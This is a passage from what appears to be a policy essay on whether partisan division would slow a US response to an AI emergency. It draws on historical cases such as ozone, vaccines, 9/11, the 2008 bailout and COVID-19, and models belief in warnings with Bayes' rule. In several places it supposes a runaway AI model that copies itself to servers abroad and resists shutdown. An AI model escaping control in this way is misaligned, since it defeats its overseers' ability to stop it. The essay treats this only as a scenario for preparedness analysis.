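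The argument over ozone took place mostly inside a Republican administration. Donald Hodel, President Reagan's interior secretary, was sceptical and reportedly suggested that people protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Reagan sided with the State Department, which wanted a treaty, so Republican voters who took cues from him heard that the treaty was a good idea. The cost also fell on few people. Only a handful of chemical companies made CFCs, and most households would never notice which gas was in the fridge. DuPont, the largest producer, came out for international limits in 1986, when it could see a market for substitutes.

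A later vote on the Montreal Protocol comes close to a natural experiment. Hydrofluorocarbons, the chemicals that replaced CFCs, do little harm to ozone but warm the climate. In September 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve an amendment that phases them down. All the votes against came from Republicans, even though the main manufacturers supported the amendment. Industry's attitude was much the same as in 1988, but the amendment was about climate change. The parties had also grown further apart on almost everything since then, so the change of subject can't fully explain the split.

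Genetically modified food caused more public fear, though there was less scientific evidence of danger. In 1992 the first Bush administration decided that such food needed no special approval, and the Clinton administration kept the policy, so neither party could defend its own president by attacking it. Environmental groups and organic growers led the opposition. Pew found in 2014 that only 37% of American adults thought the food was generally safe, compared with 88% of scientists in a leading scientific association. Opinion barely differed by party. In 2016, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats told Pew that genetically modified food was worse for health than other food.

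Congress was a little more divided. Vermont required labels on genetically modified food from July 2016, and food companies objected to the cost of meeting different rules in different states. Pat Roberts, a Republican senator from Kansas, and Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat from Michigan, negotiated a national disclosure rule that overrode Vermont's. It passed the Senate by 63 to 30 and the House by 306 to 117, and President Obama signed it. Most of the opponents were Democrats who thought it too weak. The law preempted state rules, which is also the subject of the most bitter AI fight in Congress. It won votes from both parties because it replaced the state rule with a federal one, and surely also because the label cost food companies little.

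### Two vaccines

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people judge risks, argues that how a subject enters public life can matter more than its content. His best example is the vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV). Both viruses spread through sex and can cause cancer, hepatitis B of the liver and HPV of the cervix, so one might expect a conservative parent to object equally to either vaccine.

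Federal health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991. Over the following years, most states added it to the vaccines that schools require, usually through health departments that few voters were watching. Parents heard about it from their child's doctor, and more than 90% of young children eventually received it.

In June 2006, regulators approved Merck's HPV vaccine, Gardasil, for girls and young women. Merck lobbied state legislatures to require it for school, which would have created a large market before a competitor arrived. In February 2007 Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered that girls entering sixth grade receive it. Religious conservatives objected that the state was interfering in decisions about their daughters' sexual lives, and others suspected Merck's motives. The Texas legislature overturned the order within months. Many parents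 first heard of the vaccine through news coverage of the political dispute. By 2012 only about a third of teenage girls had completed the course.

Kahan and colleagues also tested part of this account in an experiment published in 2010 on Americans with different cultural outlooks. People divided most sharply over the HPV vaccine when the experts on each side seemed to hold the values people would expect of that side. The division shrank when an expert who seemed to share the opponents' values argued for the vaccine.

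The infant vaccine and the HPV vaccine are less comparable than they look. Infants see a doctor several times in their first year anyway, whereas the HPV vaccine then required three visits from a healthy teenager, and people are less likely to think about sex when the patient is a baby. Low uptake is also not the same as a party split. Kahan sorts people by cultural outlook instead of party, and the politician who ordered the vaccine in Texas belonged to the same party as his loudest critics. The comparison still supports the idea that a fight among politicians can attach a medical question to an older dispute, and that a quiet decision by an agency may avoid this.

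### How far voters follow their leaders

Experimenters can isolate the influence of political leaders by randomly assigning people to be told different things about where the parties stand. Polls taken over twenty years can't separate that influence from everything else that happened in the period.

Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, gave Americans arguments about offshore oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had come to the country as children. The researchers had tested beforehand which arguments people found strong. Some participants learned nothing about the parties' positions, some learned which side each party took and that the parties were close together, and others learned that the parties were far apart. In the first two groups, a strong argument beat a weak one,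 even among people whose party was on the other side. Participants in the third group followed their party whether its argument was strong or weak, and then felt surer of their opinion.

If that result carries over to AI, the danger is that voters will come to see the parties as sharply divided over AI. Good evidence about a runaway model would then persuade fewer of the people who most needed persuading.

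For *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2018), Barber and Pope asked Americans in early 2017 about ten policies, including the minimum wage and gun background checks, on which Trump had voiced both liberal and conservative views. They could truthfully tell some people that he held the liberal position and others that he held the conservative one. Republicans who were told that Trump supported the liberal policy were roughly 15 percentage points more likely to support it themselves. This is a large effect for one survey sentence that went against the party's usual position, although most Republicans would have given the same answer without it.

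A Republican president who ordered the shutdown of a dangerous model could probably win over many doubtful Republicans. If he called the danger invented, he could probably also lead many Republicans to dismiss it.

Endorsements from only part of a party can help too. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, studied support for an energy law. Partisan reasoning changed when people learned that the law had supporters in both parties, but not when they learned that the parties had reached a consensus. It also changed when the researchers gave people a reason to form an accurate opinion. If a few Republican and Democratic senators endorsed an emergency order together, they might therefore raise support for it more than a joint statement by party leaders would, and a joint statement would be much harder to get.

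Experiments on AI have so far addressed the question only indirectly. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. The chatbot persuaded participants 28% less, and they argued back more, when they had first read a short message describing it as biased against their party. The experiment tested an attack on a messenger, not a leader's position on AI policy, but a company or agency that one party has spent a year calling biased would similarly be at a disadvantage when issuing emergency warnings. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects. Positive messages reduced support for regulation, which suggests that a short text can still change opinions on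 AI rules.

Voters don't always follow their political leaders. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two subjects on which many American conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news more were more sceptical about climate change, and their scepticism rose and fell with what leaders were saying. Their views on evolution had no connection with political news, presumably because people learn about evolution from church and family long before they hear politicians discuss it. Trump's influence was similarly limited in August 2021, when some of his supporters in Alabama booed him for recommending COVID-19 vaccination.

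AI may already be another example. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes polling for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes preemption. Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm, even though Trump had just ordered a campaign against state AI laws. The institute's *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* adds that voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. These voters may still have been following leaders, since Hawley, a Republican, was on their side. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) likewise found that a majority of registered voters favoured stricter rules in April 2026, after Trump, Cruz and Sacks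 had argued that such rules would help China.

### Conditions that predict a split

The cases suggest four conditions under which the parties are likely to divide. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Case | One party leads the call for action | Remedy costs many people or a powerful industry dearly | Politicians fight over it in public | Tied to an older party quarrel | Did the parties split? |
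|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, then less |
| HPV vaccine | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Genetically modified food | Partly | No | A little | No | Barely |
| Ozone, 1988 | No | No | A little | No | No |
| Hepatitis B vaccine | No | No | No | No | No |

Of the conditions considered, a public fight and a link to an older dispute best match which technologies divided the parties. The 2022 vote on the Montreal Protocol is consistent with this. But six cases can't establish much, especially when the conditions were chosen after the outcomes were known. The conditions also affect one another, because a costly remedy gives politicians something to fight about.

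Warnings about AI still come from both parties. Biden issued the first major order and Trump blames Democrats for the alarm, but Hawley and Bannon, both on the right, have raised it too. Democrats will probably become the main voices in January 2027, when they take over the committees of Congress and their chairs start warning about AI on the news. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate, some Republican voters will respond by worrying less. Scientists may not be able to reach everyone either. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that AI had not polarised the public, but that the parties differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

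Who pays for an emergency response to AI depends on the remedy. Halting a single model resembles the ozone case, since most customers could switch to a competitor's model with some disruption, much as refrigerator makers switched gases. A pause on all frontier development would be closer to a cap on carbon emissions, because it would hurt some of the country's largest companies and the many savers who own their shares, and nobody sells a substitute.

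DuPont's support made it easier for a Republican administration to accept limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas Anthropic's support for AI rules made leading Republicans suspect the company of plotting against its competitors.

One condition for a technology to divide the parties is that politicians make the decisions about it, and AI easily meets that condition. Presidents have issued executive orders on AI, legislators have fought over federal preemption of state AI laws, and super PACs have spent millions. Technical work such as CAISI's testing of models can go on with little public attention, much as hepatitis B vaccination was added to school requirements, but a shutdown order would probably not go unnoticed. Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement on mild measures can make the parties seem closer than they are, because some legislators support a modest rule as the most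 they will accept and others support it as a first step.

AI touches several older political quarrels, including those over the size of government, "woke" technology companies and, because data centres use so much electricity, climate change. A bill's sponsor can sometimes avoid these quarrels. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend presented it as a matter of transparent technology instead of criminal justice reform. They had help from a computer science professor and from the bail industry, which the software threatened. Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed 129 state legislators and found that both parties were willing to listen to academics about AI's risks, although only about 2% of those invited took part.

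By this account, AI already meets two of the conditions and partly meets the other two. The gap between the parties over licensing, data centres and a general pause is more likely to widen than to shrink. A power to halt one dangerous model has a better chance of support from both parties, because it would hurt fewer people and does not closely match any existing dispute. But a president who used it against a political enemy would make it a partisan issue.

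### Where the comparison fails

Few Americans in 1998 could see global warming for themselves, so most relied on someone else's account. Many already have their own experience of AI. They use it at work, worry that it will take their job, or live near a planned data centre and have seen their electricity bill rise. Voters whose bills have risen need less guidance from a party, and Republican opposition to local data centres grew in 2026 while Trump was promoting them. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found that Americans liked plans for building data centres best when they protected consumers from both high costs and environmental damage.

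Personal stakes don't guarantee agreement between the parties, however. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey by Borwein and colleagues of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The researchers sorted people into four groups by what they expected AI to do to jobs, prices and product quality. People who saw a threat wanted rules to delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and help for workers who had to move. These beliefs already lined up with people's politics. The researchers think a politician could easily exploit the division, but they also say opinions could change as people get used to the technology. An experiment registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which ran from August to November 2026, should help show how flexible these opinions are. It asked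 people to reflect on different parts of their identity, such as their economic position, before dividing $100 among organisations that deal with different effects of AI.

The politics of AI are also moving much faster than those of the older cases did. Global warming took about twenty years to divide voters deeply, and nuclear power had been in commercial use for two decades before the parties took opposite sides. Over a single weekend, Trump went from ignoring extinction warnings to calling them a hoax. Party loyalties were weaker in the 1980s, so a treaty that passed by 83 to 0 then might struggle today even if it met none of the four conditions.

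A partisan fight over one part of AI policy may also spread to others. In 1990 the parties agreed about the six problems in Guber's polls. By 2010 they had moved apart on all six, including air pollution and the loss of rainforests, which politicians had argued about far less than global warming. A voter who learns to see data centres or chatbot bias as the other party's cause may come to see shutting down a runaway model the same way, without ever hearing an argument against it.

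## Whether past emergencies brought the parties together

The record since 2001 suggests that legislators often unite for a few days or weeks after an emergency, but that the public is much less predictable. Democrats' approval of President George W. Bush rose from 28% in August 2001 to 84% on 21 September, ten days after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington. President Trump's approval did not rise when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. People who expect an AI emergency to override party lines are assuming that the public would react as it did in 2001.

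### The rally effect

John Mueller, the political scientist who popularised the idea of a rally effect in the early 1970s, expected the public to rally behind the president after international events that involved the president directly and were specific, dramatic and sharply focused. A blackout caused by foreign hackers using AI would fit that description, but an AI model's escape from a laboratory in California would fit it less well.

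*Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson, 2003) compares two explanations for public rallies behind a president in a crisis. One is patriotism, because people see the president as a symbol of the country. The other is that opposition politicians fall silent or offer support, so the public hears little criticism. Hetherington and Nelson think patriotism better explains why rallies start and the opposition's behaviour better explains how long they last. Opposition leaders may also stay quiet because a rally has already begun. In 1979 John Connally, a Republican presidential candidate, criticised President Carter the day after Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran. The public reaction was so hostile that he then called on everyone to rally behind the president.

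The table shows how much rallies vary. The figures for 1991 and 2001 come from Hetherington and Nelson, those for 2011 from the encyclopedia article *Rally 'round the flag effect*, and those for 2026 from Ramsay and Gallagher's *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (2026). All are Gallup results except those in the last row, which are averages of many polls.

| Event | President's approval before | Peak | Afterwards |
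|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 61% | About 90% | Close to the old level in six to eight months |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 51% | 90% | 68% after 14 months |
| Killing of Osama bin Laden, May 2011 | 46% | 52% | 46% by the end of June |
| COVID-19, March 2020 | 44% | 49% | 43% by mid-April |
| Iran war, February 2026 | 41% | No rise | 39% after five weeks |

Big rallies are rare. Baker and Oneal (2001), in *Patriotism or Opinion Leadership?*, examined all 193 US military disputes between 1933 and 1992 and found that the average rally after a use of force was too small to distinguish from chance. Rallies were larger when both parties supported the president's policy and when newspapers covered the dispute prominently. Seo and Horiuchi (2022), in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, studied 46 disputes in 27 countries and found that,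 on average, the disputes lowered support for national leaders. Many of these disputes were minor, so the averages are a poor guide to what would happen after a catastrophe, but they do show that a president can't count on a crisis to produce a rally.

Crises also seem less likely to produce a rally than they used to be. Myrick, in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, found that speeches in Congress about a foreign adversary used to be less partisan during a crisis with that country, but no longer are. Among the public, crises only briefly narrowed the gap between the parties in presidential approval. She also gave 2,500 Americans intelligence reports about threats from China. Republicans' and Democrats' views of China moved closer together when the information came from nonpartisan experts, but further apart when it came with a cue from a party's politicians.

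The Iran war is the most recent test, and it involved the president who would probably handle the next AI emergency. Polls in the first days found that between 40% and 50% of Americans supported the attack. By the second half of March, support was mostly in the 30s. A majority of voters did not think Iran had posed an imminent threat, and a Quinnipiac pollster told The Washington Times that this was why the public had not rallied behind Trump. *The myth of rally round the flag* (Cassier, 2026) reports that by May, 90% of Democrats disapproved of his handling of the war, while 73% of Republicans supported it. Trump had chosen to start the war, so people could blame him for it in a way they could not blame Bush for the 2001 attacks. Voters would probably judge an AI emergency partly by whether they thought the president could have prevented it.

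### September 2001

Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress approved $40 billion in emergency spending with no votes against. The same day it authorised the president to use force against those responsible, by 98 to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. The USA PATRIOT Act, which gave investigators wider powers of surveillance, became law on 26 October. It passed the Senate by 98 to 1 and the House by 357 to 66, and 145 of the 207 House Democrats who voted supported it.

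By then the parties were already arguing about other parts of the response. On 11 October the Senate voted 100 to 0 to make airport security screeners federal employees. House Republican leaders preferred private contractors, and on 1 November the House rejected the Senate's version, 218 to 214. The bill did not become law until 19 November. Both parties wanted safer airports, but the question of who should employ the screeners raised their long-standing disagreement about the size of government.

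Critics later blamed haste for some of what Congress did in the weeks after the September 11 attacks. The House Judiciary Committee had approved a more limited surveillance bill 36 to 0, but House leaders replaced it overnight with a text that few members had time to read. The NSA later relied on one section of the PATRIOT Act to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, until Congress ended the practice in 2015. Presidents of both parties used the 2001 authorisation of force against groups that did not exist when Congress passed it. Haste is only part of the explanation, because Congress renewed the surveillance powers several times after it had had years to reconsider them. Still, unity made it hard to object at the time, and civil libertarians fear the same would happen in an AI emergency.

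Trust in the government also rose briefly. In March 2001, 30% of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do what was right always or most of the time. Two weeks after the attacks 64% did, but the share fell to 49% by December and was almost back to its old level by July 2002. In an ABC News poll in January 2002, 69% trusted the government when asked about national security and terrorism, but 38% did when asked about subjects such as health care and education. Hetherington and Nelson conclude that people had been judging the government by its response to the crisis, and went back to their usual standards as the crisis receded.

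If an AI emergency worked the same way, Democrats might trust a Republican administration to contain a runaway model but trust it no more than before on the rest of AI policy. That trust would be enough for a shutdown but would not help much with a long recovery.

### The bank rescue of 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and other banks grew afraid to lend to one another. Five days later the Bush administration asked Congress for $700 billion to buy the banks' troubled assets. Its three-page first draft would have barred courts from reviewing what the Treasury did with the money. Congressional leaders added oversight. By 28 September the leaders of both parties and both presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported a bill, but the House rejected it the next day.

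| House vote | Democrats (for–against) | Republicans (for–against) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 140–95 | 65–133 | 205–228 |
| 3 October | 172–63 | 91–108 | 263–171 |

The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 7% on 29 September, and the broader S&P 500 fell almost 9%. On 1 October the Senate passed a revised version of the bill by 74 to 25. It raised the limit on government insurance for bank deposits from $100,000 to $250,000 and added unrelated tax breaks to attract votes. The House passed the bill on 3 October, with 32 more Democrats and 26 more Republicans voting for it than on 29 September, and Bush signed it that afternoon.

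The House's rejection of the bank bailout in September 2008 is a poor example of parties failing to cooperate, because most of the resistance came from the president's own party. Many Republicans objected to such a large intervention in the market, and members of both parties had heard from voters who were furious about rescuing bankers. Every House seat was up for election five weeks later, and members in close races were especially likely to vote no. Some Republicans blamed a speech by the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, that attacked Bush's economic record just before the vote. The speech may have changed a few votes, but it can't explain why 133 Republicans voted no.

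The cost of the four-day delay is hard to calculate. The Dow recovered more than half its loss the next day, then slid again and closed on 3 October slightly below its level after the failed vote. It fell another 18% in the week after the rescue became law. The plunge after the failed vote may have changed some legislators' minds, but neither the delay nor the law can account for most of the market's fall.

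Four days could matter far more in an AI emergency. If an intrusion doubled its reach every six hours, as in the invented example near the beginning, it would be more than 65,000 times larger after four days. But the executive could act in the meantime. In the week before the Bush administration asked Congress for the $700 billion, the Federal Reserve rescued the insurance company AIG and the Treasury guaranteed money market funds, both under existing law. These actions give some support to people who expect a president to manage the first days of an AI emergency without Congress.

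### COVID-19 in Congress

Congress handled the start of the pandemic much as it had the start of the campaign against terrorism. Only three members of Congress voted against the first emergency spending bill, which Trump signed on 6 March 2020. The CARES Act, which provided about $2.2 trillion for households, companies and hospitals, took longer. Senate Democrats blocked it on 22 and 23 March because they wanted more help for workers and hospitals and stricter oversight of a $500 billion fund for large employers. After they won changes, the Senate passed the bill 96 to 0 on 25 March. The House approved it two days later by a voice vote, so there is no exact count.

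The next large relief package took nine months to pass. The one after that, in March 2021, passed without any Republican votes. By then a Democrat was president, the economy was recovering and the parties disagreed about how much more help people needed.

### How people behaved during the pandemic

While senators were negotiating the CARES Act, supporters of the two parties were already behaving differently. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021), in *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes*, surveyed 3,000 American adults on 20–23 March, about a week after Trump declared a national emergency. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say they were avoiding contact with others (by 17 percentage points), avoiding gatherings (12 points) and washing their hands more often (9 points). These figures adjust for age, sex, race, income, education, state and whether people lived in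 a city or the countryside. For most behaviours, the difference between the parties was larger than the difference between people who earned $50,000 and $150,000, or between those with and without a degree.

In the same survey, 77% of all respondents said they were avoiding gatherings and 85% said they were washing their hands more.

Survey respondents may exaggerate, and Democrats might have overstated their caution. Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Polarization and public health* by using location data from about 45 million mobile devices. They counted visits to shops, restaurants, hotels and other places from late January to mid-July 2020, then compared strongly Republican counties, where Trump won about 81% of the vote in 2016, with counties where he won about 41%. After adjustments, the strongly Republican counties had 11.5% more visits in the week of 6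 April and 15.2% more in the week of 11 May.

Most people in both kinds of county stayed at home. Visits across the country fell by 64% between late January and the week of 6 April, and the difference between the two kinds of county that week was equal to only 6.5% of that fall.

The gap between the parties in both studies might reflect something other than party. Democrats tend to live in dense cities, which the virus reached first and where officials issued stay-at-home orders earlier, so they had more reason to be careful. Allcott and colleagues therefore compared counties in the same state in the same week and adjusted for local orders, cases, deaths, population density, the share of residents over 65, income, types of job and weather. These adjustments narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it, and the researchers found no similar gap in the same months of 2019.

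County data don't directly show how individual Democrats and Republicans behaved, so Allcott and colleagues also surveyed 2,000 people. Strong Democrats said they had cut their contact with others by 72%, and strong Republicans by 68%, a small difference. Strong Republicans also predicted fewer cases over the coming month than strong Democrats did. The researchers offered some participants money for accurate predictions, in case people were answering out of party loyalty, but found no evidence that this reduced the gap.

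*A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) used phone data and 13,334 survey responses from April 2020 to February 2021 to compare how cautious Republicans and Democrats were about Covid-19. The gap between the parties lasted throughout that period, even among people with a heightened risk of dying. Republicans were less cautious, although they are older on average and the virus was most dangerous to old people.

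Local danger, age and income, the most obvious alternative explanations, do not account for the difference. But the evidence does not prove that party loyalty caused it, and Gadarian and colleagues say explicitly that their results are not causal.

### Deaths before and after the vaccines

*Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) matched 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to voter records from 2017. It used pre-pandemic years to estimate how many people of each party would normally have died each week, and counted deaths above that number as excess.

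| Period | Excess deaths, Republicans | Excess deaths, Democrats | Gap after adjusting for age and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021, before all adults could get a vaccine | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points |
| April to December 2021, after all adults could get one | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 points |

The first gap is too small to distinguish from zero. The second is large and is widest in counties where few people had been vaccinated, which is what one would expect if Republicans died at higher rates because fewer of them took the vaccine.

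The study lacked data on who had been vaccinated and what each person died of. Most of the gap came from Ohio, and in Florida it was generally not statistically significant. An earlier version, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic* by Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, put the later gap at 10.4 points, so the size of the gap depends on the data and methods. Republicans may also have differed from Democrats in underlying health or insurance. But such differences existed in 2020 too, when the gap was close to zero, so they could explain the later gap only if they became more dangerous in 2021.

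In *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA*, Elder and O'Brian (2026) followed a group of Americans born mostly between 1977 and 1982. Between 2020 and 2022, the most conservative members died at higher rates than the most liberal, and deaths from COVID-19 were not the only reason. Elder and O'Brian suggest that conservatives had become less willing in general to see doctors and follow their advice. Some of the gap in Ohio may therefore reflect a wider loss of trust in medicine, although a slow loss of trust would not by itself produce a sudden change in mid-2021.

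*The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability*, which compared counties, found that the virus first killed mostly in Democratic, internationally connected cities. Between October 2020 and February 2021, before most people could get a vaccine, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had up to three times the death rate of Democratic-leaning ones. Wallace and colleagues, however, found no gap between individual Republicans and Democrats in that period. The two findings could both be right, because if a county does little to stop a virus, Democrats who live there catch it too. The harm would then show up in a comparison of counties but not in a comparison of neighbours.

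Harm could spread in the same way during an AI emergency. If some companies or towns ignored an order to disconnect infected computers, those computers could still be used to attack everyone else's.

### Canada in 2020

Canadian parties cooperated much more closely at first. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government had no majority in the House of Commons, so it needed votes from other parties. In March 2020 it proposed an emergency aid bill that would have let ministers tax and spend without Parliament's approval until the end of 2021. The opposition objected, the government dropped the clause, and the bill passed on 25 March, the same day the US Senate voted on the CARES Act.

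Eric Merkley, Aengus Bridgman and colleagues read all 1,260 Twitter posts by Canadian members of Parliament that mentioned COVID-19 in the first three months of 2020. None called the danger exaggerated, and all three main national parties promoted social distancing about equally. The researchers also surveyed 2,499 Canadians on 2–6 April 2020. After adjustment for ideology and personal characteristics, supporters of the three parties did not differ significantly in how seriously they took the virus or how much they kept their distance from others. Canadians with consistently right-wing views were somewhat less worried, but party loyalty did not add to this.

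Canada faced much the same virus and sacrifices as the United States, which suggests that party leaders contributed to the difference. This is not proof, because Canadians disliked each other's parties less to begin with. Having an outsider to blame may also have helped unite Canadians. 47% of Conservatives blamed the Chinese government for the outbreak. But Americans divided even though Trump also blamed China.

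Canadian unity weakened as the restrictions continued. In early 2022 truck drivers and other protesters blocked central Ottawa over vaccine rules, and Trudeau invoked the Emergencies Act to remove them. The Commons approved this by 185 to 151, with the Conservatives opposed. *Mass Polarization in Canada* (Merkley, 2023) lists the blockade and the debate over COVID-19 policy among the reasons for concern about the country's politics. *Canadians still divided on pandemic protests, polling shows* (Canseco) reports that sympathy for the protesters lingered, especially among Conservatives and the young.

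### What an AI emergency would have in common with these cases

The parties united most easily when people could see the harm, agreed on its cause, had an outside enemy to blame and did not have to make sacrifices for long. The attacks of 2001 met all four conditions for most Americans. In the 2008 financial crisis, the damage was obvious, but the culprits were American bankers rather than an outside enemy, and the House hesitated to pass the bank rescue. COVID-19 came from abroad, but people had to make sacrifices for two years.

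The blackout described earlier, in which criminals use AI agents to attack electricity companies, would do best on these tests. Everyone affected could see the harm, and if the criminals were foreign, there would be an outside enemy. Engineers might restore power within days, but investigators could take weeks to establish the cause, and in the meantime the parties could blame different culprits.

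A runaway model would be harder to unite the parties against. The company responsible would be American, and its executives might have given money to a party. Copies of the model might keep appearing on new servers for months, so officials would have to keep asking for cooperation long after the first alarm. The public would see little until the copies did serious damage.

The theft of a model's weights by a foreign intelligence service involves the clearest enemy but almost no visible harm. The Iran war showed that an enemy is not enough to unite the parties if voters doubt that the threat was imminent.

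Preventing a disaster could also make the next shutdown order harder to defend. If officials shut down a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, the public sees only a disrupted service. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers before the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated. A president who prevented an AI disaster could face the same suspicion, particularly from the other party's voters.

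Trump's past statements make a surge of support like the one after the September 11 attacks unlikely while he is president. Democrats have campaigned against his handling of AI, so they would have little reason to stay silent after a disaster. He could still get broad cooperation without a rise in his approval, since most Democrats already want stricter AI rules and many Republicans would probably follow his lead. If he kept calling the danger a hoax, the 2020 pandemic suggests that many of his supporters would take fewer precautions.

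The view that a visible emergency would override party lines is therefore about half right. In all three American cases Congress passed major laws within weeks, and in March 2020 most people in both parties changed their behaviour almost at once. But even when Congress hurried, it took days to act, and the public's cooperation became more partisan as the emergency went on. Americans would probably put up with losing a popular AI model for three days, whoever was president. Keeping it switched off for a year would require the kind of patience that the public had lost by 2021.

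## How party division delays a response, step by step

If a developer told the White House that one of its models had copied itself to rented servers abroad, distrust between the parties could slow the response. Officials and voters might not believe the warning, Congress might refuse money or powers, states and companies might resist orders, and foreign governments might hesitate to help. Direct evidence shows that people discount messages from sources they think are partisan, and that states fight orders from presidents of the other party. The claim that party division would delay Congress, companies or foreign governments in an AI emergency rests more on theory and on evidence from slower crises.

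### Believing the warning

Party division matters little while the developer's engineers are detecting a problem, but it matters more once people outside the company have to decide whether to believe them.

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far a piece of evidence should change someone's belief. It needs three numbers: how likely an emergency seemed beforehand (the prior), how often a real emergency leads the source to issue a warning, and how often the source issues a warning when nothing is wrong. If the prior is 10% and a real emergency produces a warning 90% of the time, then

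chance that the warning is true = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × false-warning rate).

A hearer who thinks the false-warning rate is 10% concludes that there is a 50% chance the warning is true. If another hearer thinks the rate is 60%, that chance falls to about 14%. Both started with the same belief, heard the same warning and reasoned correctly, but they now differ by 36 points.

The table shows this calculation for 1,000 occasions, 100 of them real emergencies. It also includes a source that the hearer expects to play down danger, staying silent in half of all real emergencies and giving a false warning only 2% of the time.

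| | Trusted source | Source thought to raise false alarms | Source thought to play danger down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings when the emergency is real | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Warnings when nothing is wrong | 90 | 540 | 18 |
| Chance that a warning is true | 50% | 14% | 74% |
| Chance of an emergency if the source says nothing | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Many Democrats probably think Trump plays down danger. If he announced that a model had escaped, they would have good reason to believe him, because he has spent months calling such things a hoax. His silence would be much weaker evidence that no model had escaped. A Republican who thinks Anthropic exaggerates to win favourable rules is closer to the middle column, and would need to hear the same warning independently from a second source they trust, which would raise their belief in it from 14% to 60%.

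The distrustful listener may also be right to doubt the warning. If the source really does raise false alarms 60% of the time, 14% is the correct estimate of the chance that its warning is true.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's ChatGPT experiment gives some idea of how much distrust matters in practice. Before talking to ChatGPT, some participants saw a blank screen, and others read an even-handed notice that AI systems can be biased. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of this last group also read true details about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's Sam Altman and saw a photograph of him with Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever they were likely to dislike.

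People who saw the blank screen moved 1.20 points towards the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34% of them gave up their mistaken belief entirely. Those who saw the photograph moved 0.86 points, and 22% gave up the belief entirely. The even-handed notice, a general reminder that AI makes errors, made no detectable difference, so the suggestion of party bias put people off.

The margin of error on the 28% loss of persuasion runs from 16% to 40%. That loss is much smaller than in the Bayes example, where distrust removes almost 90% of the warning's effect. It is roughly the loss we would expect if hearers thought the false-warning rate was 16% instead of 10%. The loss was no larger among people who disliked the other party most, which is hard to square with the view that affective polarisation causes disbelief. But the participants were chatting about rent control and trade deficits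 for a few minutes, with nothing at stake.

Hurricane Irma was a better test of behaviour in danger. In September 2017, as the storm approached Florida, the radio host Rush Limbaugh and other conservative commentators suggested that the media were exaggerating hurricane warnings. Elisa Long, Keith Chen and Ryne Rohla later used smartphone location data to see who left. About 45% of likely Clinton voters evacuated, compared with 34% of likely Trump voters. The gap remained among people who lived within 150 metres of each other. It had not appeared in earlier hurricanes, so the commentators are the most likely cause. Florida's Republican governor, Rick Scott, was urging people to leave, which suggests that a warning from a leader of their own party does not always persuade people.

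### Getting a law through Congress

A president can take the first steps alone, but a longer response needs Congress. In *Pivotal Politics*, the best-known account of when Congress can act, Krehbiel argues that the deciding vote is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, not the one that gives a bill a simple majority.

In his model, policies lie along a line. Each legislator has an ideal point on it and votes for whichever is closer, the bill or the existing law. Suppose strictness towards AI companies is measured from 0 to 100, having no law counts as 10, and the sixtieth senator's ideal is 15. Having no law is 5 points from that ideal, and so is a bill at 20. The senator will therefore vote against anything stricter than 20, even if 59 colleagues want 50.

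Now suppose a warning about a runaway model moves the pivotal senator's ideal to 35. Doing nothing is now 25 points away, so the senator will accept anything up to 60. If the senator does not believe the warning, the limit stays at 20, even if all of the other 59 do.

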